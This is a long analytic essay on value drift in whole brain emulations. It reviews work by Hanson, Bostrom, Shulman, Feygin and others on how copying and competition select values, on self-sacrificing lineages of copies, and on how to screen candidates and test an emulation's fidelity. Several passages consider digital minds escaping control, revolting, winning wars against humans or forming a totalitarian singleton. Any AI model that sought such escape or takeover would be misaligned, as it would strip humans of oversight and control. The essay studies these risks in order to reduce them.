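Shared biology is a better anchor for values because it lies outside the culture. Each human generation is born with much the same tendencies, whatever their parents believe. An emulation would inherit those tendencies along with the brain, but a society of emulations might have no infants. The economist Robin Hanson, one of the first to work out how such a society might function, expected in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that early technology would be unable to create a baby's brain or model how a child's brain develops.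 New members would start as copies of adults, with whatever drift those adults had accumulated. Their hunger, hormones and tiredness would come from software that somebody could change. Hanson expected emulations with faulty hormonal regulation of emotion to go mad or attempt suicide, so operators could disrupt the shared biology by accident. Even in humans, biology constrains values only loosely, since people with the same biology have both kept slaves and campaigned to free them.

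Institutions can refer back to a fixed text, such as a constitution. Sacred texts seem to have slowed change in the religions that had them. But the values of the judges and priests who interpret a text drift along with everyone else's, so the text restrains a society only as long as its interpreters want it to. Operators could counter this by repeatedly restarting emulated judges from a saved state, but that would create other problems. Of these possible restraints on drift, only biology pulls people back without anyone deciding that it should, and emulation would weaken it considerably.

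### Whether some drift is acceptable

The advocate also appealed to centuries of change in human values that hardly anyone regrets, but people judge such changes by the values they ended up with. If each generation counts as one step, the historical record is also too short to reveal a weak pull or rule one out. Hanson notes that a few centuries span only about a dozen generations, and all of recorded history about 200. Nobody chose the largest changes, such as the shift from foraging to farming and the states, slavery and epidemic disease that followed. Foragers who had foreseen this might well have called it a loss.

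Hanson (2025) defends change more generally in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By his summary, they argue that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in new circumstances, and that minds containing anything of value are rare, so powerful AIs will probably kill us and have worthless lives themselves. Hanson objects that the same reasoning would condemn any descendants who had changed through selection or training, including human ones. We could divide future people into a small "us" and a large "them" and conclude that "they" must never exist. He finds this absurd, and doubts that happiness is rare, that past selection predicts nothing, and that all our influence has to come at the start. He suggests there might instead be a long period in which people respond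 to what changing minds do and reward what they like.

Hanson's objection counts against the view that all change is total loss. The 2010 argument depends only on the weaker claim that uncorrected changes add up. His long period of rewards would be one form of correction, but only while the people giving the rewards kept their own values and the power to enforce them. He also sees no reason to worry more about changes that happen faster by the clock, since he measures change by the number of events the minds live through. Marta's brother might disagree, because he has only twelve years to get used to changes that took her sixty.

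Operators might be able to foresee some drift. In a discussion of Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argued that the human taste for ice cream and artificial sweeteners was predictable, because evolution gave us rough detectors for things that helped our ancestors survive, and new products trigger them. By the same reasoning, an operator could look for features of a virtual world that would trigger an emulation's old desires in new ways. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in this way. If he is right, an operator could prepare for the cruder temptations and still miss the changes that most affected a person's outlook.

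Some writers, like the 2010 advocate, would accept drift to avoid something worse. A reader commenting on *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* reports that Hanson fears the obvious way to prevent drift, which is for a civilisation to keep its values fixed by staying quiet and perhaps not settling other stars for a billion years. He would rather allow some drift. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues that values will shift dramatically over long periods in any case, so a future handed over to AIs should be compared with one that has also drifted.

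That is a reasonable way to compare two plans, but how much drift an operator is accepting depends on whether there is a pull back toward the original values. Drift stays limited if there is one, and otherwise keeps growing for as long as the emulation runs. An operator might sensibly accept a century of uncorrected drift to get through an emergency but refuse to accept it permanently.

### How copying selects values

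Selection can shift a population's values even if no individual changes. Hanson's 1994 article assumed that emulation would arrive before human-level AI, so employers would still pay for human work. He imagined an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her spouse, job and possessions, but the copy will start from scratch, so she asks whether it would find its life worth living. She agrees if it could repay the loan for its hardware and still live tolerably. She reasons the same way about each further copy, until wages fall to the lowest income she would accept on a copy's behalf. Lawyers who wanted more are then out of work, and copies of her make up much of the profession.

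The other lawyers still want what they did before, but they have become a small minority. Hanson expected something similar in many trades. The early emulations willing to work for the lowest pay would soon set the dominant values, and billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill nearly every job. Investors would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, because such people would be the most likely to repay a loan.

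Hanson thought human reproduction was too slow for selection to keep up with a changing world, even at the rate of the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. An emulated copy is an adult who can start work at once, so the population of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for it.

Copying also passes on values more reliably than raising a child does. This is awkward for operators, because selection can act only on inherited traits. The more faithfully operators preserve an emulation's values from copy to copy, the more efficiently competition can select among lineages.

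A small advantage is enough. Suppose a lineage makes up 0.1% of the population and grows 1% faster than everyone else in each copying cycle. The ratio of its members to all the others begins at 1 to 999 and multiplies by 1.01 each time, so the lineage reaches half the population when

(1/999) × 1.01ⁿ = 1, or n = ln 999 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694

At one cycle a week, 694 cycles take about 13 years, compared with over 17,000 years at one human generation per cycle. A lineage that started out a thousand times rarer would need only twice as many cycles, and one with a 10% advantage would need about 72.

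The lineage takes a third of the 694 cycles to reach 1% of the population. During that time, an operator who compared each emulation with its earlier self would find nothing wrong. The operator would notice the drift only by counting the lineages and seeing which were growing.

The calculation treats the advantage as constant, but it might shrink. Hanson points out that a large family of copies would lack diversity of thought, which would handicap it in creative work. His assumption that AI would come later also looks less plausible than it did in 1994. If an AI could do the lawyer's job for less, nobody would lend her money to copy herself. The other uses people had for emulations would then determine which ones multiplied, and so which values spread.

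### What competition might remove

Hanson did not expect emulations to become as poor as possible. Emulations that avoided copying would lose ground, but so eventually would those that copied themselves recklessly for company. Over many copyings, selection would favour whatever gave a lineage the best long-term financial return and remove "frills" that did not contribute. Selection would also change attitudes to death. An emulation that thought losing a copy was no worse than forgetting a drunken party could take gambles that others refused, and its lineage would profit.

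Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) warned that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely eliminate happiness, humour and conscious experience, as Shulman reports in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group post that summarises the relevant chapter, artificial minds might outsource more and more of their thinking and become less distinct as individuals. If consciousness did not help them earn a living, they might lose that too, leaving an advanced civilisation with nobody conscious to enjoy it.

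A participant in the 2010 discussion suggested more simply that an emulation could probably make more copies of itself by deleting its capacities for humour and empathy. Another participant objected that this assumed those capacities had no useful function in the mind. The first admitted that the example was weak, but replied that present human minds and values might be badly suited to the very different environment in which emulations would live.

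The objection is partly right, but competition protects a trait only to the extent that it improves people's work. People who cannot understand their colleagues are usually worse at their jobs, and a team that laughs together may work better. But competition could preserve Marta's ability to sense when a client is unhappy and still penalise the evenings she spends with her brother, so that she loses the time when she most wants to use her empathy.

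Members of the reading group had a similar argument about comfort. One held that even very poor emulations could live in what we would call luxury, without pain, cold or sickness. Another replied that they would keep these comforts only if the comforts didn't distract them from work. Happiness might last longer if happy workers worked harder, but the chapter leaves open whether they would.

### Lineages that sacrifice their own members

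Shulman argued that competition would favour what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's aims. Their advantage comes from being able to delete members freely. A worker's output varies considerably with tiredness, boredom and distraction, so a superorganism could save an emulation at its most productive, start a copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards to free the hardware for a fresh one. Shulman estimated that this might increase output several-fold on tasks shorter than an hour. For longer jobs, the group could save the worker again after it had learned what it needed and use that version for the remaining pieces.

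A superorganism could also improve its members by teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, using the best performers as the model for the next generation and deleting the rest. Emulations that wanted to keep living would try to escape. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity gain would let the superorganism outbid them for the computers they run on. If a threefold gain in output meant three times as many copies per cycle, the lineage in the earlier calculation would reach half the population in six to seven cycles.

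That is an extreme case, since extra output wouldn't turn entirely into extra copies and much work depends on months of shared memory. But the willingness to die need not be rare. Shulman points out that some people think a close enough copy is all that matters for survival, and that a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life. Even a selfish emulation has a reason to encourage that willingness, because if she cares equally about two future copies of herself, she will want them to care equally about each other. A reading group participant noted that egoists who feel no connection with their copies might agree to almost anything on the copies' behalf.

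One country could ban such practices, but Shulman doubts that the ban would last. Economies might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon overtake its rivals, which would then have to drop their bans or submit. Such a country might also be more willing to go to war. Suppose a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's people. Ordinary emulations would each face a 90% chance of death, while members of a superorganism would regard the losses as routine replacement on a large scale.

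Shulman calls his paper a very brief sketch, and its productivity figures are guesses. But he describes how competition could undo one country's careful work, so operators who preserved their own emulations' values perfectly could still lose control of the future to someone else's emulations.

### Hanson's defence, and selection as a cure

Hanson accepts much of this forecast but is less troubled by it. *Superintelligence 18* quotes him comparing people who reject a future of emulations to parents who disown their children. He says parents should first ask whether the child has betrayed a core value or only an opinion they picked up. Foragers despised the habits of farmers, and farmers despised those of industrial society. Hanson asks readers to study the lives of emulations from the inside, including what they enjoy and what they criticise about us. If readers still want to disown them,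 he cannot confidently say they are wrong.

This is good advice for anyone who condemns an unfamiliar way of life at first sight, but it has a weakness as a test of whether values have survived. On Hanson's own account, selection would favour people who value life even when it is hard, so most emulations would say that their lives were worth living. That might be true, and important if so, but it would not show that the people who lost out had been wrong to want something more.

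His later essay, *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, treats selection as a possible remedy for drift. Hanson argues that today's cultures change quickly from within, differ little from one another and face little pressure to survive. Norms and status markers are hard for one person to change, so he thinks they improve mainly when whole cultures compete. Without that competition, cultures may be drifting towards ways of life that cannot sustain themselves. He sees falling fertility as one result, and estimates that the innovation still to come equals a little over half a century of progress at past rates.

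Emulations or human-level AIs could solve the population problem, but they would inherit their makers' culture, and perhaps its drift. Hanson expects selection among them to be much stronger, because falling wages would expose them to poverty, disease and war. When a reader asked whether a virtual world could easily prevent these, especially disease, Hanson mentioned computer viruses. Cheap communication would make their cultures more alike, while the upheaval of the transition might make them more varied. Relative to their general pace of change, he sees no reason for their internal drift to be much faster or slower than ours. He therefore regards strict control over digital minds as a neglected drawback of AI safety, since it could stop them from forming separate cultures that might correct the drift.

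Selection would supply the pull that the critic thought was missing, but towards whichever values survive. In the earlier calculation, a 10% pull kept Marta's values about 2.3 units from where they started. If the same pull led towards a point 50 units away, her values would settle around that point just as stably. Hanson's remedy could rescue a civilisation drifting towards collapse, which would be very valuable, without preserving any particular person's values.

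### Copying limits and the singleton

Hanson argued in 1994 against banning emulation or copying, because someone would do it in another country or in secret, and a delay would make the eventual change more sudden and more unequal. He preferred a tax on emulations and copies to compensate those who lost out. A tax could also weaken selection. It would have to prevent just under 1% of the favoured lineage's copies in each cycle to cancel the 1% advantage in the example. The authorities would need to know which lineage to tax, and that lineage would have an incentive to move somewhere without the tax.

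A cap on the total population would not help. The 694 cycles describe shares of the population, and a lineage can increase its share by replacing others even when the total stays the same. An effective limit would have to apply to each lineage separately.

A participant in the reading group proposed something close to this, in which each family of copies would count as a single citizen, with a fixed number of votes and a basic income, and would have to support its own members. Copies that had grown very different could apply to leave, within a yearly quota that depended on economic growth. Other participants found gaps. If a family may delete its members, it is hard to see how the law could protect them from threats and abuse. Families that spent their income on many poor members would still account for most of the people alive. More efficient families might also use force, hacking or politics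 to take resources from the rest. The proposer assumed an authority strong enough to prevent this. A critic replied that such an authority amounts to a singleton, and that any system becomes workable once you assume one.

Shulman thinks that emulation would make a singleton easier to create. A government could staff its police and civil service with copies of one trusted emulation and replace each copy from the saved state before its views had time to change. It could have as many of these officials as other residents. Rival states could form joint inspection teams from each side's copies, limit them to short public messages so that they could not leak secrets, and gradually merge into a single system. That system could enforce copying limits everywhere and end the pressure on each state to match the most ruthless one. It could also, in Shulman's words, "create an appalling and permanent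 totalitarianism". The outcome would depend on whose values were in the saved state. One participant in the 2010 discussion was fairly relaxed about this, and thought that a singleton with somewhat benign values would badly damage the future without destroying it.

Hanson sees dangers in control itself. He argued in 1994 that violence is more common between segregated groups than between people who live and trade together, and he advised letting emulations participate in society as fully as possible. He warned in a later essay that digital minds kept as slaves may eventually revolt, with bad results for humans. A singleton would stop selection but not undirected drift. If its leaders' values drifted, no rival could replace them, and a saved state would preserve their earlier values only as long as the leaders chose to keep using it.

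A singleton might also come too late. Shulman expects emulations would probably try to create one, if they could, to escape the competition. But by then the competition might already have given them quite inhuman values, which the singleton would enforce. He therefore thinks the best chance may be to influence the character of the earliest emulations, starting with the choice of people to scan.

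## Choosing whom to emulate and recording their values

Every later copy would start with the values of the first people scanned. A faithful emulation of a cruel person would be cruel, and better engineering would only make it more faithful. Operators who came to regret their choice might be unable to recall all the copies. They would also be unable to compare the emulation with the original person, because today's methods of mapping a brain destroy it. They therefore have to find out whatever they will want to know about that person's values while the person is alive.

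### One person, a small team or a thousand

Operators who choose a single exceptional person can examine her far more closely than they could examine a crowd, and they know exactly whose values they are trying to keep. But one mistake about her character would ruin the project. A small team of AI safety researchers would understand the danger from the start and could use their extra speed to reduce it. The 2010 proposal relied instead on its thousand varied professionals to restrain one another. Its author added that ordinary people can easily grasp the danger of emulating a sociopath, so they are more likely to notice when the safeguards are weak.

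Suppose that screening still lets through one dangerous person in every hundred, and that each choice is independent of the others.

| Number emulated | Chance that at least one is dangerous | Chance that most are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | about 1 in 5 billion |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | negligible |

The large group is the safest choice if serious harm takes a majority, and the worst if one person can do it alone. One person might be able to if she could copy herself in secret or get faster hardware. A participant in the 2010 discussion thought emulation would be safe for humanity only if no person or small group ever ran much faster than everyone else, including other emulations.

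Another participant doubted that mutual restraint among the thousand professionals would stop them from treating biological humans badly. Checks and balances work between parties of roughly equal power, but ten thousand accelerated emulations might soon be able to win a war against the rest of the world.

### The 2018 selection scheme

The most detailed proposal is in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, by Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018). They compare choosing whom to emulate with deciding what sort of god to have, because they expect an emulation to begin with all of the original person's traits, change with experience and soon become superintelligent.

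Feygin and her co-authors looked at how other institutions choose people. They rejected a popular election and would instead choose people for the qualities that one legal scholar wanted in US Supreme Court justices, which were competence, impartiality, empathy and wisdom. NASA's early astronauts were volunteers who trained for a year, with about 570 hours of classes, and a similar period would give candidates for emulation time to back out. The Human Genome Project barred its own laboratory staff from donating DNA, in case they felt pressed to volunteer. Feygin and her co-authors would bar the emulation project's staff and their families for the same reason.

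Their ideal candidate is between 21 and 65, friendly, charitable and averse to conflict, and has long been content. They would prefer someone better at finding problems than at solving them, since software could supply more of the problem-solving. They would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, a stroke, dementia, a conviction for violent crime or any of several psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial personality disorder, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

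Selection has three stages. First, the project advertises as widely as possible and collects basic facts about each applicant and a short essay on why they want to be emulated. Those who remain take personality tests, which the project makes rather long and tedious to discourage half-hearted applicants. A small group then lives with the researchers for as long as the budget allows, so the researchers can see how they behave outside the application process.

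The scheme also specifies which values candidates should hold, using a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Feygin and colleagues want candidates who care a lot about achievement, self-direction and stimulation, because such people tend to be satisfied with life. They also want candidates to value universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for the people one knows), and to have little interest in power or tradition. But Schwartz arranges his values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Achievement is next to power and opposite universalism and benevolence, so the ideal candidate would score highly on values that usually conflict. Operators could drop achievement from the list and lose little, since the only reason for including it is that people who value it tend to be more satisfied with life.

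The aversion to conflict is also a doubtful advantage, because a group whose members are meant to restrain one another needs people who will confront a colleague.

The paper concludes that the best choice would be an experienced AI researcher who understands the risks or, better still, a team of safety researchers emulated at once, in case one of them behaves badly. Some of the best-qualified people would probably already be working on the project, which would make them ineligible, and the rest would know well what the selectors hoped to see.

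A harder problem is that the scheme assumes donors survive the scan, since it plans lifelong support for them after they lose all their privacy. If the scan kills donors, healthy people in their prime have the most to lose by volunteering. Many volunteers might therefore be old or terminally ill, and the age limit and medical exclusions would rule out many of them. The rest might be unusually altruistic, or unusually keen on immortality or power, and an essay about their motives would not reliably show which.

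Wei Dai gave two reasons to worry even if the people to be emulated are chosen carefully. The first is that power might corrupt them. The second is that people might reach selfish values on reflection, or such values might even be correct, in which case choosing thoughtful candidates would not help. He also asked why the first emulations, once they had power, would bother to emulate anyone else. The advocate he was arguing with replied that they would probably emulate many like-minded people and would not make themselves sole ruler. The advocate may be sincere, but has never held that kind of power.

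### Whether good character survives power

The earlier table assumes that failures are independent, but power might corrupt nearly everyone who has it. If there is a 20% chance of that, recruiting more people will not reduce that chance.

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* describes small-scale tests of the effects of power, using games played for real money in which leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn. A leader could choose an option that raised their own pay and lowered the group's total. The experimenters varied the number of followers and how much discretion the leader had. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more discretion were more corrupt. The second study followed 240 participants over time and found the most corruption among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone at the start. Leaders'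 honesty predicted how they behaved at first but did not protect them from the effect of power.

The finding about honesty makes it less likely that choosing honest people would solve the problem. It is consistent with earlier experiments summarised in CEIBS's *Does power corrupt the mind?*, in which powerful people were more likely to lie for gain or to pay themselves at their followers' expense.

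Other research gives character a larger role. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. People who felt powerful behaved more selfishly if being moral was a weak part of their identity, and less selfishly if it was a strong part. Lamprinakos, a marketing researcher, reported experiments in 2024 showing that power can increase or reduce cheating, depending on what the person was already thinking about ethics.

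The largest review of how power affects people, led by Tyler Sabey, covers more than 400 studies and nearly 270,000 people. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), the review found that power mainly makes people feel better and act more freely, which leads some to help others and some to aggression or sexual harassment. If this is right, choosing the right person matters more for an emulation than for an ordinary job, because power will amplify small faults as well as virtues.

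*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), a narrower review, pooled 106 results on helping, giving and cooperation. It measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between the powerful and powerless groups in standard deviations. When experimenters gave people actual power over others, g was −0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 0.15). When they only made people feel powerful, usually by asking them to recall or imagine having power, g was −0.03. Neither figure differs reliably from zero.

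Power made participants more generous when other people could see what they did (g = 0.75), but seemed to make them less generous when nobody could (g = −0.37). The interval for the second estimate just includes zero. If this difference holds up, a selection team that lives with a candidate and sees her being kind to everyone learns very little about how she would use power in private.

This result warrants caution. It rests on 10 visible and 13 hidden comparisons, all from samples that Zhu and colleagues class as Eastern. Four of the visible comparisons appear to be two experiments, each entered from both an unpublished and a published source, because the group sizes and proportions of women match exactly. The table of individual studies also lists some negative effects beside intervals that lie entirely above zero.

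Exact replications would be better evidence than pooled averages, but no exact replication of the leader experiments, successful or failed, has come to light. The unpublished results in the review average −0.16 and the published ones −0.03. This difference could easily be chance, so there is no clear sign that publication bias has exaggerated the harm.

None of these experiments gave participants anything close to the power an emulation might have. Participants controlled small sums for a short time, then went home to families and employers who could still object to their behaviour. An emulation might command thousands of copies of herself for subjective decades and answer to people who think too slowly to follow what she is doing. Operators therefore cannot use the experiments to estimate how likely a good person is to stay good. The experiments do give them a reason to prefer people with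 strong moral commitments, and a stronger reason to keep what those people do with their power visible to others. It may also be safer to give an emulation status than power. A meta-analysis of 132 samples found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour and status with less, so operators could honour an emulation for her work without letting her decide what happens to others.

### What to record before the scan

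Once operators have chosen Marta, they need a record of her values that will still be useful when she is gone. They could not rely on asking her emulation what she used to care about. In a test for *Personal values in adolescence and their associations with metabolic biomarkers in adulthood*, people rated how important various values had been to them at 15 or 16, and rated them again a month later. Most of the correlations between the two sets of memories were between .56 and .73, and for cherishing familiar people the figure was only .37. (A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 that the first answers were no guide to the second.)

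Schwartz's questionnaires are a reasonable place to begin. The original asks people to rate 57 values from −1, "opposed to my values", to 7, "of supreme importance". Many people find this too abstract, so a later version describes imaginary people, such as a woman who wants others to recognise her achievements, and asks respondents how similar each one is to them. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021, *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*) tested a revised version with 53,472 people. It measured 15 of its 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, so a project that recruited worldwide could use it. It would also detect the change that matters most in Marta's case, because it counts devotion to a brother as benevolence and devotion to strangers as universalism.

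A questionnaire will not show how far Marta would go for either, so operators need to see her make choices, including some with real money and some she believes nobody will trace back to her. Because the 2018 scheme requires full openness with volunteers, she would have to agree beforehand to some unannounced tests.

Interviews can add her reasons, which a list of ratings leaves out. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built an AI interviewer that spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults for their life story and views on society. The participants also took surveys, a personality test and five economic games with real stakes. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview and survey answers and asked it to predict that person's replies to 150 other survey questions.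 It got 72.8% right, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their first replies 79.5% of the time.

The language model used no brain data, yet its accuracy was two thirds of the way from blind guessing to the consistency of people's own repeated answers. A damaged emulation could do as well by drawing on Marta's memories of what she used to say. Choices in the economic games were harder to imitate. Participants' choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average, while the model's predictions were off by 0.29, slightly worse than when it knew only facts such as age and sex. Operators should therefore record many choices that have consequences, even though these take longer to collect than opinions.

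*Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that comparing simulations' answers with participants' recorded answers is a narrow test, because no one who knew the participants well questioned the simulations. Before the scan, Marta's brother and colleagues could write down what they think she would do in various situations and how sure they are. While she is alive, operators could compare these predictions with what she does to learn whose judgement to trust later. Her brother may be better than any questionnaire at detecting when she is only being polite.

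Marta's emulation will remember the tests she took and may repeat her old answers to be consistent. Operators should prepare several versions of each question and keep some sealed, with her answers, until they need them. Marta should also record instructions about which changes she would welcome in herself, whether a process she approved of could justify a result she would have hated, and whether she agrees to operators ending a copy and restarting from an earlier one.

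### How much adults' values ordinarily change

People's moral judgements vary a good deal from week to week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six imaginary situations. They asked again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. Nearly half of the ratings (49%) changed, and 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other. Judgements about killing a patient for his organs were the most stable, with only 8% reversed.

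Most research on how adults' values change covers three years or less and uses easily recruited participants, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*. Two studies covered much longer periods. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 for 12 years. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) followed 242 German peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, from their late twenties to their mid-forties, and also analysed 26 years of data from a national survey.

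| Source | What people answered | People | Gap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | moral dilemmas | 288 | 6–8 days | correlation .66 |
| Park and colleagues | social survey | 1,052 | two weeks | 79.5% identical |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | four broad groups of values | up to 194 | about 3½ years | correlations .48 to .69 |
| Leijen and colleagues | nine separate values | 1,599 | 12 years | average correlation .44 |

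Much of the change suggested by the low 12-year correlation (.44) is probably noise. In the Dutch data, the average correlation was .53 after one year and about the same after three, which would be odd if people's values were steadily drifting. If only passing moods and imprecise questions keep the one-year correlation below 1, dividing .44 by .53 gives a rough estimate of .83 for the correlation between people's lasting values in 2008 and 2020. The German results fit this. Differences within the same person over time made up about 45% of the variation, but steady trends explained only 3 to 6%.

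People's values can also stay largely the same through upheaval. In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, scores on broad groups of values correlated between .71 and .78 across two surveys, and the average scores hardly changed.

Some people's values change far more than others'. Leijen and colleagues compared how each person ranked the nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The median correlation was .70, but a quarter of people scored below .47, and a few had almost reversed their priorities. The youngest generation changed most, with a median of .51. In the German national survey, all the values studied kept changing until about age 40. Operators who want stable values to start from therefore have some reason to prefer candidates over 40 to the 21-year-olds whom the 2018 scheme would admit.

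The desire for power was the least stable of the nine values over the 12 years, with a correlation of .38. It was also the least stable in an Australian study with a two-year gap, at .26. A candidate who scores low on power, the value selectors fear most, may therefore score higher when tested again.

All these studies followed biological people in ordinary lives, and the longest ran for 26 years. They provide no evidence of how sixty years as an emulation would affect someone.

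### Two sittings as a yardstick

Suppose Marta answers 150 survey questions, then answers them again two weeks later. She gives the same reply to 120 of them, or 80%, close to the average that Park and colleagues found. After the scan, her emulation takes the same survey and matches her first answers on 111 questions, or 74%.

An operator who expected a perfect match would conclude that a quarter of Marta's opinions had gone. But Marta herself changed 20% of her answers in a fortnight, so the most that the copying can be blamed for is the other 6 points. Even those could be luck. If the questions are independent, the standard error of a score near 80% is

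√(0.8 × 0.2 / 150) ≈ 3.3 percentage points

and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times larger, or about 4.6 points. Two sittings by an unchanged person would produce a gap of 6 points or more about one time in five.

The emulation has therefore passed, but so would the language model in the earlier experiment, which scored about 73% without any access to a brain. The test is too short to tell them apart. With 1,500 questions, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.5 points, so a gap of 6 points would be about four standard errors. Real answers are not independent, since someone who changes her mind about one tax may change it about others, so operators would need even more questions.

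They would also do better to give the test more than twice. Suppose Marta takes it five times and answers 90 of the 150 questions the same way every time. If her emulation's answers to the other 60 vary, it is behaving as she did. But if she always said she would lend her brother money and the emulation says it would not, that single answer deserves investigation, even when the total score looks normal.

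The standard has to be Marta's own variation, because an average would be too strict for a changeable person and too lenient for a steady one. It should also cover more than a fortnight. Sittings spread over several years would show how much she varies between good times and bad. They would also help operators interpret the last sitting if it differed from the rest, since she would take it just before a fatal procedure.

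## Building the emulation and checking that its values match

After the scan, Marta's brain no longer exists. The builders have images of its tissue, a record of her values and a large set of equations, and they have to guess some of the numbers in those equations. A bad enough guess would cause the emulation to have seizures or talk nonsense, which would be obvious. A smaller error might produce someone who can talk to Marta's brother about their childhood for hours but doesn't much care whether he is all right.

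### Errors that speech and memory would not reveal

Sotala describes a value as a concept the brain has learned to associate with reward. The emulation could therefore accurately store everything Marta knew about her brother but attach a weaker feeling to it. It might still say that it loves him, because it remembers saying so.

Brain chemistry is one likely source of such an error, since electron microscopes reveal very little of it. With expansion microscopy, technicians can stain four to six kinds of protein at a time, and up to about 20 in repeated rounds, but they have to choose the stains before anyone is sure which proteins matter. If they leave out a protein that matters, the builders must fill the gap with typical values from other people's brains, which would make the emulation a little more like other people than Marta was. The builders probably can't add a missing stain later,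 although they can correct a wrong equation and start again from the same images.

### Signalling, plasticity and frozen connections

A brain model needs rules for signalling and rules for plasticity. The signalling rules determine how a neuron responds to its inputs over the next few milliseconds, given its present state. The plasticity rules determine how the connections between neurons change. After a burst of activity, some synapses strengthen or weaken for a fraction of a second to a few seconds, while others undergo longer-lasting changes over minutes or hours. Over days and weeks, the brain also grows new synapses and removes old ones.

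Biologists have known the basic equations of signalling for decades and have checked them against recordings. Plasticity is harder to study, because a destructive scan gives only one picture of each synapse, and researchers cannot watch the synapse change inside a living brain. They can stimulate neurons in a dish repeatedly, but nobody knows whether rules fitted to laboratory pulses also hold for the brain activity of someone having a conversation. Sleep, stress, hormones and genes all affect what a brain retains, but the fitted rules mostly leave them out.

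Most present models therefore keep the long-term connections fixed. According to the 2026 cost estimates, long-term plasticity would only about double the memory and computation a model needs, so the main obstacle is missing data. To get the data by experiment, researchers would have to grow neurons of each type for one to three months, stimulate them in a chosen chemical setting, then preserve and examine them. Each measurement would show the result at a single moment. A million measurements might cost $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and nobody knows how many are needed.

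A frozen emulation of Marta might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It could not form lasting memories, which would keep it from drifting but also from living as Marta did.

The same author argues that an emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules would probably be coherent, but would drift from the original person much as people change under long-term exposure to a drug. It would still be recognisable as Marta, but with altered emotions, learning and personality. The author reasons that signalling is robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak, but that learning is delicate. Benzodiazepines impair new memories, lack of sleep stops the brain from consolidating them, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. Wrong rules might also push an emulation into states that no living brain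 can enter, and experience with drugs would not help predict what happens there.

The author expects people to differ mainly in their wiring, so researchers could work out most of the plasticity rules once and adapt them to each person with little extra work. But the enzyme example suggests some differences are in the rules. If builders gave Marta's emulation an average person's rules, it would start with her values and then learn from experience as somebody else would.

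A simple model of learning shows how such an error could stay hidden. Suppose that Marta's brain assigns a value w to making a bet, and after each bet moves w a small fraction of the way towards the outcome, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If she learns equally fast from both, a fair bet ends up with an average value of zero and she has no reason to gamble. Now suppose that the emulation learns from wins at a rate of a = 0.0011 and from losses at b = 0.0010. On average, w settles at

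w = (a − b)/(a + b) = 0.0001/0.0021 ≈ 0.048

The emulation now treats a fair bet as if it were a gift worth about 5% of the stake. The average shift is 0.0005 after ten bets and about 0.03 after 1,000, and it has almost reached its limit after 5,000. The emulation would remember each bet correctly. An operator would find nothing wrong on the first day, and might attribute the change to experience if they tested the emulation years later.

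### Brain damage and moral judgement

Injuries and drugs offer a partial test of the 2026 argument, because they alter the brains of people who can still answer questions. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps generate social emotions, is especially relevant. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to this region on both sides. The patients were unusually willing to approve of a repellent act, such as pushing a man into the path of a runaway trolley, if it saved more people.

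They would seem normal in most conversations about right and wrong. According to a review of such cases, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, these patients typically judge dilemmas as most people do, including whether to cheat on taxes, except when someone has to cause serious bodily harm with their own hands. The patients also tend to judge an act by its outcome and neglect the intention behind it, so they may misjudge someone who tried to hurt another person and failed.

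An operator who asked only about taxes would pass an emulation with the same fault. Questions about personal violence would be more revealing. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people seldom reverse their judgement about killing a patient for his organs, so a reversal by the emulation is less likely to be ordinary variation.

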